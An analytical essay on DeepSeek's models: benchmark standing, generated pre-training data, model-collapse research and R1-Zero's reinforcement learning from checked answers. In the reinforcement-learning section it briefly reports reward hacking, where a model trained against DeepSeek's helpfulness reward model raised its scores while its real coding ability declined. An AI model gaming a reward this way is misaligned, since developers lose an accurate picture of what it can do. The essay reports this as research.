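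Scores also depend on the testing setup. V4.1-Flash scored between 65.5% and 74.2% on DeepSWE, depending on the software that connected the model to its tools, and DeepSeek used the 74.2% score in its comparison with Opus 5. CAISI used one standard agent and capped the number of tokens on its agentic tests, which may put models that use many tokens at a disadvantage. Artificial Analysis found that the October version of V4.1-Flash used 210 million tokens on its tests, against a median of 140 million for comparable models.

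AIME 2025 is the best check on R1's mathematical ability, because its problems did not exist when R1 was trained. R1 still solved about three quarters of them. If its score on the 2024 problems had come from memorisation, its 2025 score should have been much lower. Tuning probably accounts for part of the difference between DeepSeek's estimates and the outside ones, perhaps a few months, but R1's mathematical ability was real.

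### How much of "near-frontier" DeepSeek has earned

DeepSeek was about four months behind the frontier in January 2025 and, on most independent estimates, four to eight months behind in spring 2026. Premise 1 is therefore true if "near-frontier" allows for a lag of that size, but not if it means matching the best models in every area.

DeepSeek's models have clearly been near-frontier in competition mathematics, and R1 was also near-frontier in programming contests. V4-Pro came close to the frontier on science questions. There is a good case that V4.1-Flash is near-frontier in everyday coding and office tasks, though the evidence comes mainly from DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek's models are too far behind to be usefully called near-frontier in factual recall without tools, expert scientific work and the harder kinds of hacking. The same is true of V4-Pro on unfamiliar software tasks and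 abstract puzzles.

DeepSeek's models came closest to the frontier mostly in subjects where answers are easy to check. This may be because training on checked answers produced much of their ability, or because benchmarks in those subjects were the first to become too easy. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

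## Human-written and model-written text in pre-training

The strong version of Premise 2 is that synthetic data can replace even the trillions of tokens of human text used in pre-training. DeepSeek's record supports this only if its base models learned a good deal from generated text, and the company says that V3-Base did not.

### What V3-Base and V4 learned from

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes V3-Base's 14.8 trillion training tokens only in general terms and does not break them down by source. The data included more mathematics and code, more text in languages other than English and Chinese, and less repetition than the data for V2. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company acknowledges that V3-Base may have acquired knowledge indirectly from answers generated by OpenAI models, which appeared on some of the web pages in its training data.

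Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many chatbot answers were in the pre-training data. The model's knowledge ends in July 2024, about 20 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most e-books and much of the web are older than ChatGPT, so chatbot answers probably made up a small part of the data. But even 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens would be almost 15 billion, more than three times the size of the set DeepSeek later used to fine-tune R1.

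DeepSeek's specific denial about OpenAI's outputs covers the "cooldown", the last part of pre-training, when developers reduce the learning rate, which controls how far each batch of text moves the parameters. Many developers save their best data for this period. DeepSeek kept V3's learning rate constant for most of the first 10 trillion tokens, cut it tenfold over the next 4.3 trillion, and kept it low for the final 500 billion. The denial covers the period when adding another company's answers would probably help most, but outsiders can't check it without the data.

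*DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek extended the V3 corpus to more than 32 trillion tokens for V4, particularly emphasizing long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports. The company's filter for auto-generated pages would catch a site with thousands of near-identical pages, but would probably miss a good ChatGPT answer pasted into a forum.

DeepSeek also added some "agentic data" during mid-training to improve V4's coding. Mid-training is a late phase in which the model still predicts the next token but trains on a narrower selection of material. Agentic data usually means records of an agent's plans, its commands and the output of its tools. People rarely write such records by hand, so models probably generated much of this material. DeepSeek doesn't say how much agentic data it added or which models, if any, generated it. In the V4 model card, DeepSeek (2026) says only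 that pre-training "primarily" used public data and data licensed from other companies.

The base models' scores don't establish what the agentic data contributed. V4-Pro's base model did better than V3.2's on one coding test, HumanEval (76.8% against 62.8%), but worse on another, BigCodeBench (59.2% against 63.9%). Neither test involves long agent tasks, where one would expect agentic data to help most. The most striking improvement was in factual recall, with V4-Pro's base model scoring 55.2% on a verified version of SimpleQA, against 28.3% for V3.2's. V4-Flash was trained on almost as much text and reached only 30.1%, which again suggests that the gain came from V4-Pro's larger size rather than from anything special in its data.

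### How small the generated share was

The data that DeepSeek deliberately generated for R1 was used after pre-training, and there was far less of it than pre-training data. R1's fine-tuning set had 804,745 examples averaging about 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. V3-Base was pre-trained on about 3,400 times as many tokens.

R1-Zero generated far more text than that during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek doesn't report the total, but it limited each answer to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 for the remaining 2,200. With 512 answers per step, the total was at most about 211 billion tokens. It was presumably much lower, because most answers would have ended well before the limit.

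| Generated text | Tokens | As a share of V3-Base's pre-training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| R1's fine-tuning set | 4.3 billion | 0.03% |
| The same set, read three times | 12.9 billion | 0.09% |
| R1-Zero's own answers, highest possible total | 211 billion | 1.4% |

DeepSeek went through the fine-tuning set two or three times, hence the second row.

Counting tokens understates the influence of this data, partly because each token had more effect on the parameters. By the end of pre-training, DeepSeek was using about 63 million tokens per update, and at that rate 14.8 trillion tokens make roughly 240,000 updates. Fine-tuning used much smaller batches, of 128 sequences. Depending on how many examples DeepSeek packed into a sequence, two or three passes through the set would take between 2,000 and 19,000 updates, about 1% to 8% of the number in pre-training. The fine-tuning learning rate also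 started about seven times higher than the final pre-training rate.

Pre-training took about 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.7 million in total. R1-Zero, R1 and the fine-tuning data together took 147,000, or over 5% as much. Generating long answers takes a lot of computing, even if the finished text is small next to a web crawl.

Post-training builds on abilities the model gained in pre-training. V3-Base could already solve 61.6% of the problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions, when the prompt included four worked examples. According to DeepSeek, the mathematics and code in pre-training contained a great deal of written reasoning, so the base model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

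A controlled experiment supports this explanation. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems. A program generated the problems, which let the researchers control the number of operations and the setting, such as a zoo or a school. They made one setting rare and included it only in the easiest problems, which had two operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 200,000 problems, half of them in the rare setting and some with as many as 20 operations.

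The models failed to carry their skills over to the rare setting when it made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data. When it made up 1%, they did much better, even on problems with 20 operations. The exact threshold may differ for a model thousands of times larger trained on real text, but the experiment shows that a small amount of the right material in pre-training can determine whether later training works.

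This result makes the stray chatbot answers in V3-Base's data harder to dismiss. OpenAI's models tend to write out their solutions step by step, and a modest number of these might have been enough for reinforcement learning to build on. But V3-Base would have had plenty of examples without them, because textbooks, forums and competition sites contain many worked solutions written by people.

### Model collapse

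DeepSeek said it filtered V4's web text to prevent model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) is the best-known account of the problem. It describes a chain of models, each trained on text generated by the one before it. The models first lose rare material, and eventually their output varies little and barely resembles the original data.

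The main cause is sampling. Suppose an expression makes up one in a million words of the original text, and the first model learns this frequency perfectly. If it then generates a million words to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that the expression won't appear. The second model then has no evidence that the expression exists, and neither does any later model. Common words last much longer because a sample is very unlikely to miss them. The problem gets worse if the neural network can't represent the true distribution exactly, or if training doesn't find the best parameters.

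Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect of repeatedly training on model-written text, using Wikipedia text and OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned the model on the Wikipedia text, had it write a continuation for every 64-token passage, fine-tuned the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, performance on real Wikipedia text got steadily worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about architecture, while the fifth-generation model wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance declined only slightly.

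The experiment exaggerates the speed of the decline in one respect. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so leaves out unusual ones. Sampling from the model's full probability distribution would preserve more of them. The theory doesn't predict a rapid collapse either. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that, in a simple model of word frequencies, the time until a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original text. A word that appeared 1,000 times would last about 100 times as many generations as one that appeared ten times.

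A more fundamental objection is that developers don't usually throw their old data away. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a chain of small language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters. The models got worse with every round when each model's output replaced the previous training data, but the loss on the test data stayed level or fell slightly when the researchers added the output to everything collected so far, including the original text.

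The models trained under the second policy also had more data, which could have explained their success. To check this, the researchers made the replaced dataset grow at the same rate, using only generated text. The models still got worse, but more slowly.

They also worked out why in a much simpler case, linear regression. Let c be the error of the first model. If new data replace old, each round adds the same amount of error, so the total after n rounds is nc. If new data join the old, each round's output is a shrinking part of the whole, and the total is at most c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which stays below 1.65c for any n. In the intermediate case, where the dataset grows but is entirely synthetic, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows slowly but without limit. After 100 rounds, the errors would be 100c for replacement, 5.2c for the growing synthetic dataset, and at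 most 1.64c for accumulation.

The "real" data in the language experiment were also synthetic. They came from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. The experiment shows that keeping a fixed original dataset stops later models from drifting away from it, but not that the original has to be human-written. It also can't show whether a model trained on GPT's stories is as good as one trained on human-written children's books.

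*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites several other studies in which the error stayed bounded when researchers kept the original data, though a bounded error can still be large. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), accumulating too much synthetic data can produce a worse final model than using real data alone. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports a proof that stability depends on having a high enough proportion of real data.

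Model collapse was never very likely for DeepSeek. It trained V3-Base on an enormous amount of human text and some output from other companies' models, which is much closer to adding synthetic text to human text than to replacing it. Removing mass-produced pages is sensible anyway, because they waste training time and take the place of better material. The research on collapse matters more for the strong version of the claim, because if a developer replaced human text with model output with each new generation of models, the models would get worse.

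### Controlled studies of generated text

Most developers who generate pre-training text want it for a single round of training, and many start from human-written pages. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the French company Pleias and several universities, reviews some possible reasons why rewording a page may help even though it adds no facts. A model memorises material better from several good rewordings than from repeated copies of the same text. Junk text also reduces how much a model learns. In one experiment on artificial biographies, mixing one part useful text with seven parts junk reduced a model's capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20.

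For the largest comparison, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, researchers trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared unfiltered web text with the rewritten pages and the textbook chapters described earlier, alone and in mixtures. They measured each model's loss on human-written English from 15 sources that it had not trained on.

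The best results came from mixtures. Models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least for the larger amounts of data. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on web text. Textbook chapters alone did clearly worse than web text, and a mixture with two-thirds textbooks also did worse. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook web text alone after about 20 billion tokens.

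So the generated text was useful only as a supplement to ordinary text. The researchers suggest that this is partly due to coverage. Web text contained the widest range of words, and loss was higher when words common in the test material were rare in the training data. But web text alone didn't give the best results, so quality evidently mattered too.

The advantage for a company like DeepSeek is probably smaller than 5 to 10 times, because the baseline was unfiltered web text. Rewriting a messy page partly cleans it, and DeepSeek already filters its data heavily. The researchers also fitted curves to the results from their small models and extended them to 400 billion parameters. These curves predict that large models trained only on rephrased text will do worse than models trained on web text. The advantage of adding textbooks also shrinks as models grow. No one has tested these predictions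 by training models that large under the same conditions.

The quality of the generator mattered surprisingly little. Models with more than about 8 billion parameters didn't reliably produce better training text than smaller ones, and an earlier study cited in *It's All Training* found diminishing returns beyond about 3 billion. Rephrasing is therefore affordable on a large scale, and a developer doesn't need a rival's best model to do it, which is relevant to Premise 3.

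*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varies the prompt, the generator and the source pages, and tests each combination by training a model from scratch on 21 billion tokens. The team used the best recipe, which still starts from web pages, to produce a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

*It's All Training* comes closest to fully replacing human-written text. The team used fine-tuned models to write questions about roughly 58,000 Wikipedia articles, along with reasoning and answers. This turned roughly 80 million tokens of source text into a corpus of almost 80 billion, called SYNTH. About a fifth of the questions called for a correction, a refusal or an expression of doubt, so that models trained on SYNTH would not learn to answer everything confidently. These models had no separate post-training.

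To isolate the effect of the data, the team trained three otherwise identical models with 600 million parameters, one on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. The SYNTH model led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. Part of this lead probably comes from more training in the test format, since the SYNTH model was trained on questions and answers throughout, while the other two had only about 100 million tokens of post-training in answering questions. The authors argue that format can't explain the whole lead, which seems right given its size.

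Still, the SYNTH model averaged only about 42% on the multiple-choice tests. It came within 5 points of Qwen3-0.6B, a similar-sized model trained on vastly more text, but did much worse on tests of broad web knowledge. The team attributes this to the limited set of source articles. A frontier model needs far more facts than 58,000 articles can cover, and someone has to write those facts down before a generator can reword them.

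SYNTH also relies on human text indirectly. An adapted version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote its questions, and a frontier model supplied examples of reasoning for the generator to imitate. Both models were trained on human writing. A new developer can therefore avoid collecting a web-sized corpus by using models from companies that did collect one, but not every developer could do this.

### Developers that use generated text deliberately

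Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known early example. Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained mostly on synthetic textbooks, matched the scores of much larger models. Later versions brought back selected web data, as *It's All Training* notes, even though Microsoft had more reason than most to continue without it. Phi-4's developers argued that synthetic text is especially good for reasoning when the training budget is large and more web text brings little improvement. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* reports that they also acknowledged that synthetic text can weaken a model's grasp of facts and make it more likely to make things up.

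Larger models have since been pre-trained on synthetic data too, usually rephrased text rather than textbooks. *It's All Training* lists Moonshot's Kimi models and Nvidia's Nemotron models among recent releases that rely on some form of rephrasing. It also says that developers have added reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1 to their pre-training data. DeepSeek's models may therefore have contributed more to synthetic pre-training by generating text for other companies to use than by serving as examples of the method.

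The clearest numbers come from Trinity Large, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture of selected web data and synthetic data. The team generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a mixture of 20 trillion, and trained the model on 17 trillion. If all the generated text went into the mixture, it made up about 40%, close to the one-third that worked well in the small experiments. The 8 trillion tokens equal more than half of V3-Base's training data and are nearly 2,000 times the size of R1's fine-tuning set.

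Trinity Large shows that a developer can train a large model on trillions of generated tokens without ruining it. Measuring how much those tokens helped would require training a second model of the same size without them, which would be very expensive, so the evidence for a benefit still comes mainly from the small experiments.

### DeepSeek as evidence for the strong version

If DeepSeek's account of V3-Base's data is right, V3 and R1 don't support the strong version of the claim. Anyone who rejects that account and supposes that DeepSeek secretly used a lot of generated text has no numbers to reason from. V4 is a little different, because its agentic data may well be synthetic pre-training text in the full sense. But the amount and effect of that data are unknown, so it can't be given much credit for V4's performance.

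Moonshot, Nvidia and Arcee are better examples, and they support mixing generated text with human writing. It is reasonable to claim that generated text can make up perhaps a third of a large model's pre-training data, and that it may let a developer get considerably more out of a limited supply of human writing. This is already commercially important, and could become more so if good new text becomes scarce. These examples don't show that generated text can replace human writing. Showing that would require training a near-frontier model almost entirely on generated text, and the closest attempt so far used far smaller models.

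If a developer can rephrase each good human-written page into several useful ones, a large collection of such pages may become more valuable to its owners.

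## Reinforcement learning from checked answers

R1-Zero is the strongest evidence for the weak version of Premise 2, that generated data can replace most human labelling after pre-training. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning that used no worked solutions. This evidence may be weaker than it seems, because people may have contributed more than the lack of worked solutions suggests, or V3-Base may already have been able to reason.

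### One training step

Each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each, or 512 answers in total. *DeepSeek-R1* includes the template that surrounded every question. The template contained instructions to reason first and then answer, with tags around each part, but no advice on how to reason.

A program then scored the answers, giving equal weight to correctness and proper use of the tags. The score did not depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a solution with two errors that cancelled out would have earned full marks.

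DeepSeek avoided reward models for these questions because a model trained against one for a long time tends to learn to exploit its mistakes. The company saw this with its own reward model for helpfulness, whose scores kept rising while the model being trained got worse at Codeforces problems.

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If an answer earns reward r, its advantage is

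A = (r − mean) / std,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards in the group. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 use the tags properly. The format reward is then the same for every answer and disappears when the mean is subtracted, so one can count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages depend on how many answers are correct:

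| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success or failure therefore has a large effect on training. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hardest questions are therefore useless for training, although the model most needs to learn from them. If a model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts, about 98% of groups of 16 will contain no correct answer.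 Very easy questions are wasted too, because a model that is right 99% of the time will get all 16 answers right in 85% of groups.

The full objective, which training tries to maximise, is the average over questions and answers of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD.

Here ρ is the probability that the current model gives the answer, divided by the probability that the model gave the answer when writing it. If ρ lies outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, the clip function replaces it with the nearer limit. For a correct answer, making it more likely increases the first term only until ρ reaches 1 + ε. For a wrong answer, making it less likely increases the term only until ρ reaches 1 − ε.

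This limit matters because DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and divided them among 16 successive updates. By the last update, the model had changed slightly since writing the answers. The limit was loose, at least in R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, where DeepSeek set ε to 10. An answer could become 11 times as likely before clipping took effect, and the lower limit had no effect because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. DeepSeek says a lower ε can remove the training signal from many tokens and make the model worse.

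The last term, βD, penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model. D is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model being trained every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could end up very far from V3-Base.

GRPO itself probably contributed little to R1-Zero's ability. It avoids training the second large model that the older algorithm, PPO, needs to predict rewards. But when DeepSeek compared the two on MATH problems with a smaller model, a carefully tuned PPO performed nearly as well.

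### What R1-Zero could do

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, which took 512 GPUs about 198 hours. At DeepSeek's assumed rate of $2 per GPU-hour, this cost about $202,000, excluding the cost of training V3-Base. Accuracy on the hardest of the five levels of the MATH benchmark rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easier levels soon reached 90–95% and stayed there. Both accuracy and answer length jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, so part of the improvement came from allowing longer answers.

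V3 is a useful comparison because DeepSeek built it from the same base model but gave it conventional post-training. The scores come from the supplement to the Nature version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| CNMO 2024 | Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad | 43.2% | 88.1% |
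| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests, as a rating | 1134 | 1444 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 49.6% | 12.2% |
| IF-Eval | Following precise instructions | 86.1% | 46.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Quality of general answers, as judged by GPT-4 | 70.0% | 24.7% |

R1-Zero did much better than V3 on problems like those it was trained on, but much worse on nearly everything conventional post-training is meant to improve. The comparison slightly favors V3, because V3's fine-tuning data already included reasoning from an internal R1 model.

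The olympiad result is particularly good evidence because R1-Zero can't have memorised the answers. The competition took place after V3-Base's knowledge cutoff, and DeepSeek took its mathematical training questions only from competitions before 2023. R1-Zero even beat the finished R1, which scored 78.8% on this test and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. The demonstrations and preference ratings that DeepSeek added for R1 were evidently not what made the model good at mathematics. They, or the extra training that came with them, did improve its programming, raising R1's Codeforces rating almost 600 points above R1-Zero's.

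DeepSeek tracked the growth of R1-Zero's self-checking by counting ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wrong", which became five to seven times as frequent during training. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. In one example, the model broke off partway through its algebra, wrote that it had reached an "aha moment", and began again.

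These counts of reflective words aren't adjusted for answer length, which also grew a lot. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran V3-Base and R1-Zero on the same 500 MATH questions. Correct answers averaged 621 characters for V3-Base and 4,965 for R1-Zero. The model may not have used most reflective words more often per sentence, though "wait" rose too sharply for length alone to explain.

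Liu and colleagues also suspect that GRPO itself lengthens answers. It commonly divides each answer's advantage by the answer's length when it works token by token. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the penalty per token that one of 1,000 tokens gets, so training favors longer wrong answers. When they trained a small model without this division or the division by the standard deviation, its wrong answers became much shorter and its accuracy held up.

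But this bias can't explain most of the increase in the length of R1-Zero's answers. It rewards brevity in correct answers, yet R1-Zero's correct answers grew eightfold, as did its wrong ones. Some of that growth comes from R1-Zero solving harder problems, which need longer solutions. R1-Zero probably wrote more mainly because writing more helped it get the right answer.

### What people still supplied

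R1-Zero learned from questions in four areas, and people had written most of them:

| Subject | Questions | Source | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exams and competitions, up to international olympiads | Match with a reference answer |
| Programming | 17,000 | Programming contests and bug reports from GitHub | Tests |
| Science | 22,000 | Multiple-choice questions, mostly in chemistry and biology | Match with the right option |
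| Logic | 15,000 | Puzzles from the web and from programs | Match with an option or number |

The answer keys and the unit tests that came with the GitHub bugs took human work to produce, but DeepSeek could collect them without paying anyone to solve the problems again.

DeepSeek also used more human questions than OpenAI had. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's list is more than twice as long, even without the logic puzzles.

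The need for known answers limits what a model can learn this way. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, which are most of what mathematicians produce, because they are hard to check. The company says it has no equally dependable check for longer and more subjective work.

The published figures for the size of the question set are inconsistent. DeepSeek drew 32 questions in each of 10,400 steps, or 332,800 in total. *DeepSeek-R1* equates this with 1.6 epochs, or passes through the data, which implies a set of 208,000 questions. The counts in the table above total 80,000, and at that size 332,800 draws would be about 4.2 epochs.

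Part of the difference might be an error in the table. The accompanying text mentions 17,000 contest problems "along with" 8,000 bug-fixing problems, whereas the table gives 17,000 for both. But the extra 8,000 would raise the total only to 88,000. R1-Zero may have trained on a larger set than the one DeepSeek describes using for R1, or the 1.6 may be a mistake. The discrepancy doesn't affect the results, but it leaves the number of human questions R1-Zero needed uncertain by a factor of about 2.5. The model would have written about 26 answers per question with the larger set and 67 with the smaller one.

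### The objection that the ability was already there

V3-Base had seen a lot of written reasoning in pre-training, so reinforcement learning may only have taught it to reason reliably. Researchers often call this elicitation, to distinguish it from learning something new.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct, and compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models solved more problems when k was small. As k reached the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems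 than its trained version at k = 128.

Training can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@256 is practically 100%. If training then makes it solve the first problem every time and the second never, its pass@1 and pass@256 both become 50%. Yue and colleagues saw something similar in one of their own training runs, where pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

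The base models could have guessed some answers by luck in 256 attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. Of 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one properly reasoned solution. On the much harder AIME, five out of six did. They also found that the base models overtook the trained ones in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

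They also argue that the base model was already likely to write the trained models' solutions. The evidence for this is more limited, and comes partly from measuring the probability that a 7-billion-parameter base model assigned to 16 trained-model answers to each of two AIME problems.

Liu and colleagues found that V3-Base, prompted with DeepSeek's template, already wrote phrases such as "Aha!", "Wait, I'm overthinking" and "Let's check if we made an error" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did this more often, but it is unclear how much it helped. When they sampled 100 R1-Zero answers to each of a set of questions, the answers with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without it on nearly half of the questions. Reflection may still help, because a model may be more likely to reconsider when an attempt is going badly, which would lower the average accuracy of reflective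 answers.

Liu and colleagues found a more serious problem with the many attempts to reproduce R1-Zero that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when it received only the question, and 0.0% when the question came in DeepSeek's template. Reinforcement learning that starts with the template will therefore produce a large improvement, but much of it is only a recovery of the performance lost by adding the template. Qwen2.5-Math's pre-training data included question-and-answer data from chat models, which may be why the model worked best without a template.

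Experiments with spurious rewards support the same conclusion. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained most of the usual benefit of reinforcement learning on MATH problems even with random rewards, whereas Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from them. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model must have had the ability already. Liu and colleagues similarly found that a small Qwen model nearly doubled its score on hard questions after training only on grade-school arithmetic problems.

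The case against R1-Zero is weaker than the case against the Qwen experiments. V3-Base behaved much more like an ordinary base model than the Qwen models did, and of the models Liu and colleagues tested, it was the least inclined to answer a question without a template. Yue and colleagues didn't test V3-Base or R1-Zero, and the spurious-reward experiments didn't use them either. V3-Base might solve as many olympiad problems as R1-Zero if it were given 1,000 attempts.

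Even if a thousand answers included a correct one, someone would still have to find it. An answer key does this during training, but a user with a new problem doesn't have one. Taking the most common answer helps little if the model is usually wrong. DeepSeek reports that voting among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Getting a model to reliably solve problems it used to solve only rarely is therefore a large practical gain, whether or not it counts as a new ability.

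### Evidence that training can add something new

Whether an ability is "already there" in the base model is a matter of degree, because a language model gives some probability to every possible text. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce the correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. The useful question is whether training makes a model solve problems that the base model would practically never solve.

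This could plausibly happen through training on easier questions. Suppose a solution requires two unusual steps, and the base model takes each of them 1% of the time. It will then find the full solution about once in 10,000 attempts, and will have only a 2.5% chance of finding it at least once in 256 attempts. But easier questions may require only one of the steps. If training on those raises the probability of each step to 30%, the model will find the full solution 9% of the time, and a group of 16 answers will include it in 78% of cases. GRPO can then reinforce correct answers to a problem that usually gave it none before.

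Zhang and colleagues observed this pattern in small models they trained on artificial arithmetic problems. Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems in the same range raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But when reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points. The improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model's success rate had been almost zero. An answer counted only if every step was correct, so lucky guesses can't account for these gains.

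Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two camps studied different kinds of problems. The standard mathematics benchmarks resemble material that base models have seen many times, so repeated sampling already finds most of the solutions. Reinforcement learning adds ability when the problems are slightly beyond what the model has mastered. This seems right, but the experiments used a model with 100 million parameters trained only on arithmetic, so the finding may not apply to V3-Base.

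The length of training may also matter. Cai and colleagues cite other work in which longer, carefully controlled runs extended the range of problems a model could solve. One of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested had trained for 832 steps, whereas R1-Zero trained for more than 12 times as many. Yue and colleagues leave open whether models trained in much larger runs would eventually overtake the base model.

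Cai and colleagues' own results are less favourable to reinforcement learning than the title of their paper suggests. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while their improved method raised it by 9.8 points. The method works in three rounds. In each round, they find 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model can solve in 256 attempts, fine-tune the model on a teacher's reasoning traces for those problems, and then resume reinforcement learning. It is striking that about 60 examples could help this much, but the new ideas came from the teacher. The result supports the view that plain reinforcement learning stops making progress, and that a little outside help can restart it.

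*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), from Renmin University and Ant Group, reports the largest test so far of the R1-Zero approach, using a base model with a trillion parameters. The trained model's results were competitive with those of frontier models on seven mathematics benchmarks. It learned faster than a version with 104 billion parameters and reached a higher level of performance. The paper describes an early "discovery" phase, in which the model became able to solve new problems, followed by a longer "sharpening" phase, in which it became more reliable at what it could already do.

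If that is typical, studies of short and long runs, or of early and late stages, could easily reach opposite conclusions. But Tang and colleagues make a substantial concession to the elicitation view when they say the discovery phase unlocks "dormant pathways". They also describe the training as free of human-annotated data. This is true of the reasoning, but rewarding correct answers still requires someone or something to determine which answers are correct.

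*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) clarifies what the "aha moment" proves by tracing the word "wait" through the training of open models. In 18 cases of reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever used the word, accuracy on MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word stayed almost absent in 17 of them. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, yet after training it wrote "wait" only four times in 2.4 million tokens. (Its starting score was low partly because of the template, the problem that Liu and colleagues had identified.) Other expressions of doubt, such as "hold on", didn't replace "wait".

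The word "wait" nearly always came from training data. In OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published every stage, its frequency rose from 0.04 uses per 1,000 tokens after the main part of pre-training to 4.03 after mid-training, which included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then raised it to a peak of 17.0. The sudden increase in R1-Zero's use of "wait" is consistent with this, since V3-Base already used the word occasionally.

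The "aha moment" is therefore poor evidence that R1-Zero invented a way of thinking. But Kou and colleagues' results also weaken one argument on the other side. If models can gain 40 points without writing "wait" or anything like it, then finding such words in V3-Base shows where R1-Zero's style came from but is weak evidence of where its accuracy came from.

Reinforcement learning probably helped R1-Zero mainly by making it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, though it may also have enabled the model to solve some harder problems that it couldn't solve before. The weak version of Premise 2 holds in either case, because DeepSeek achieved these gains without human demonstrations.

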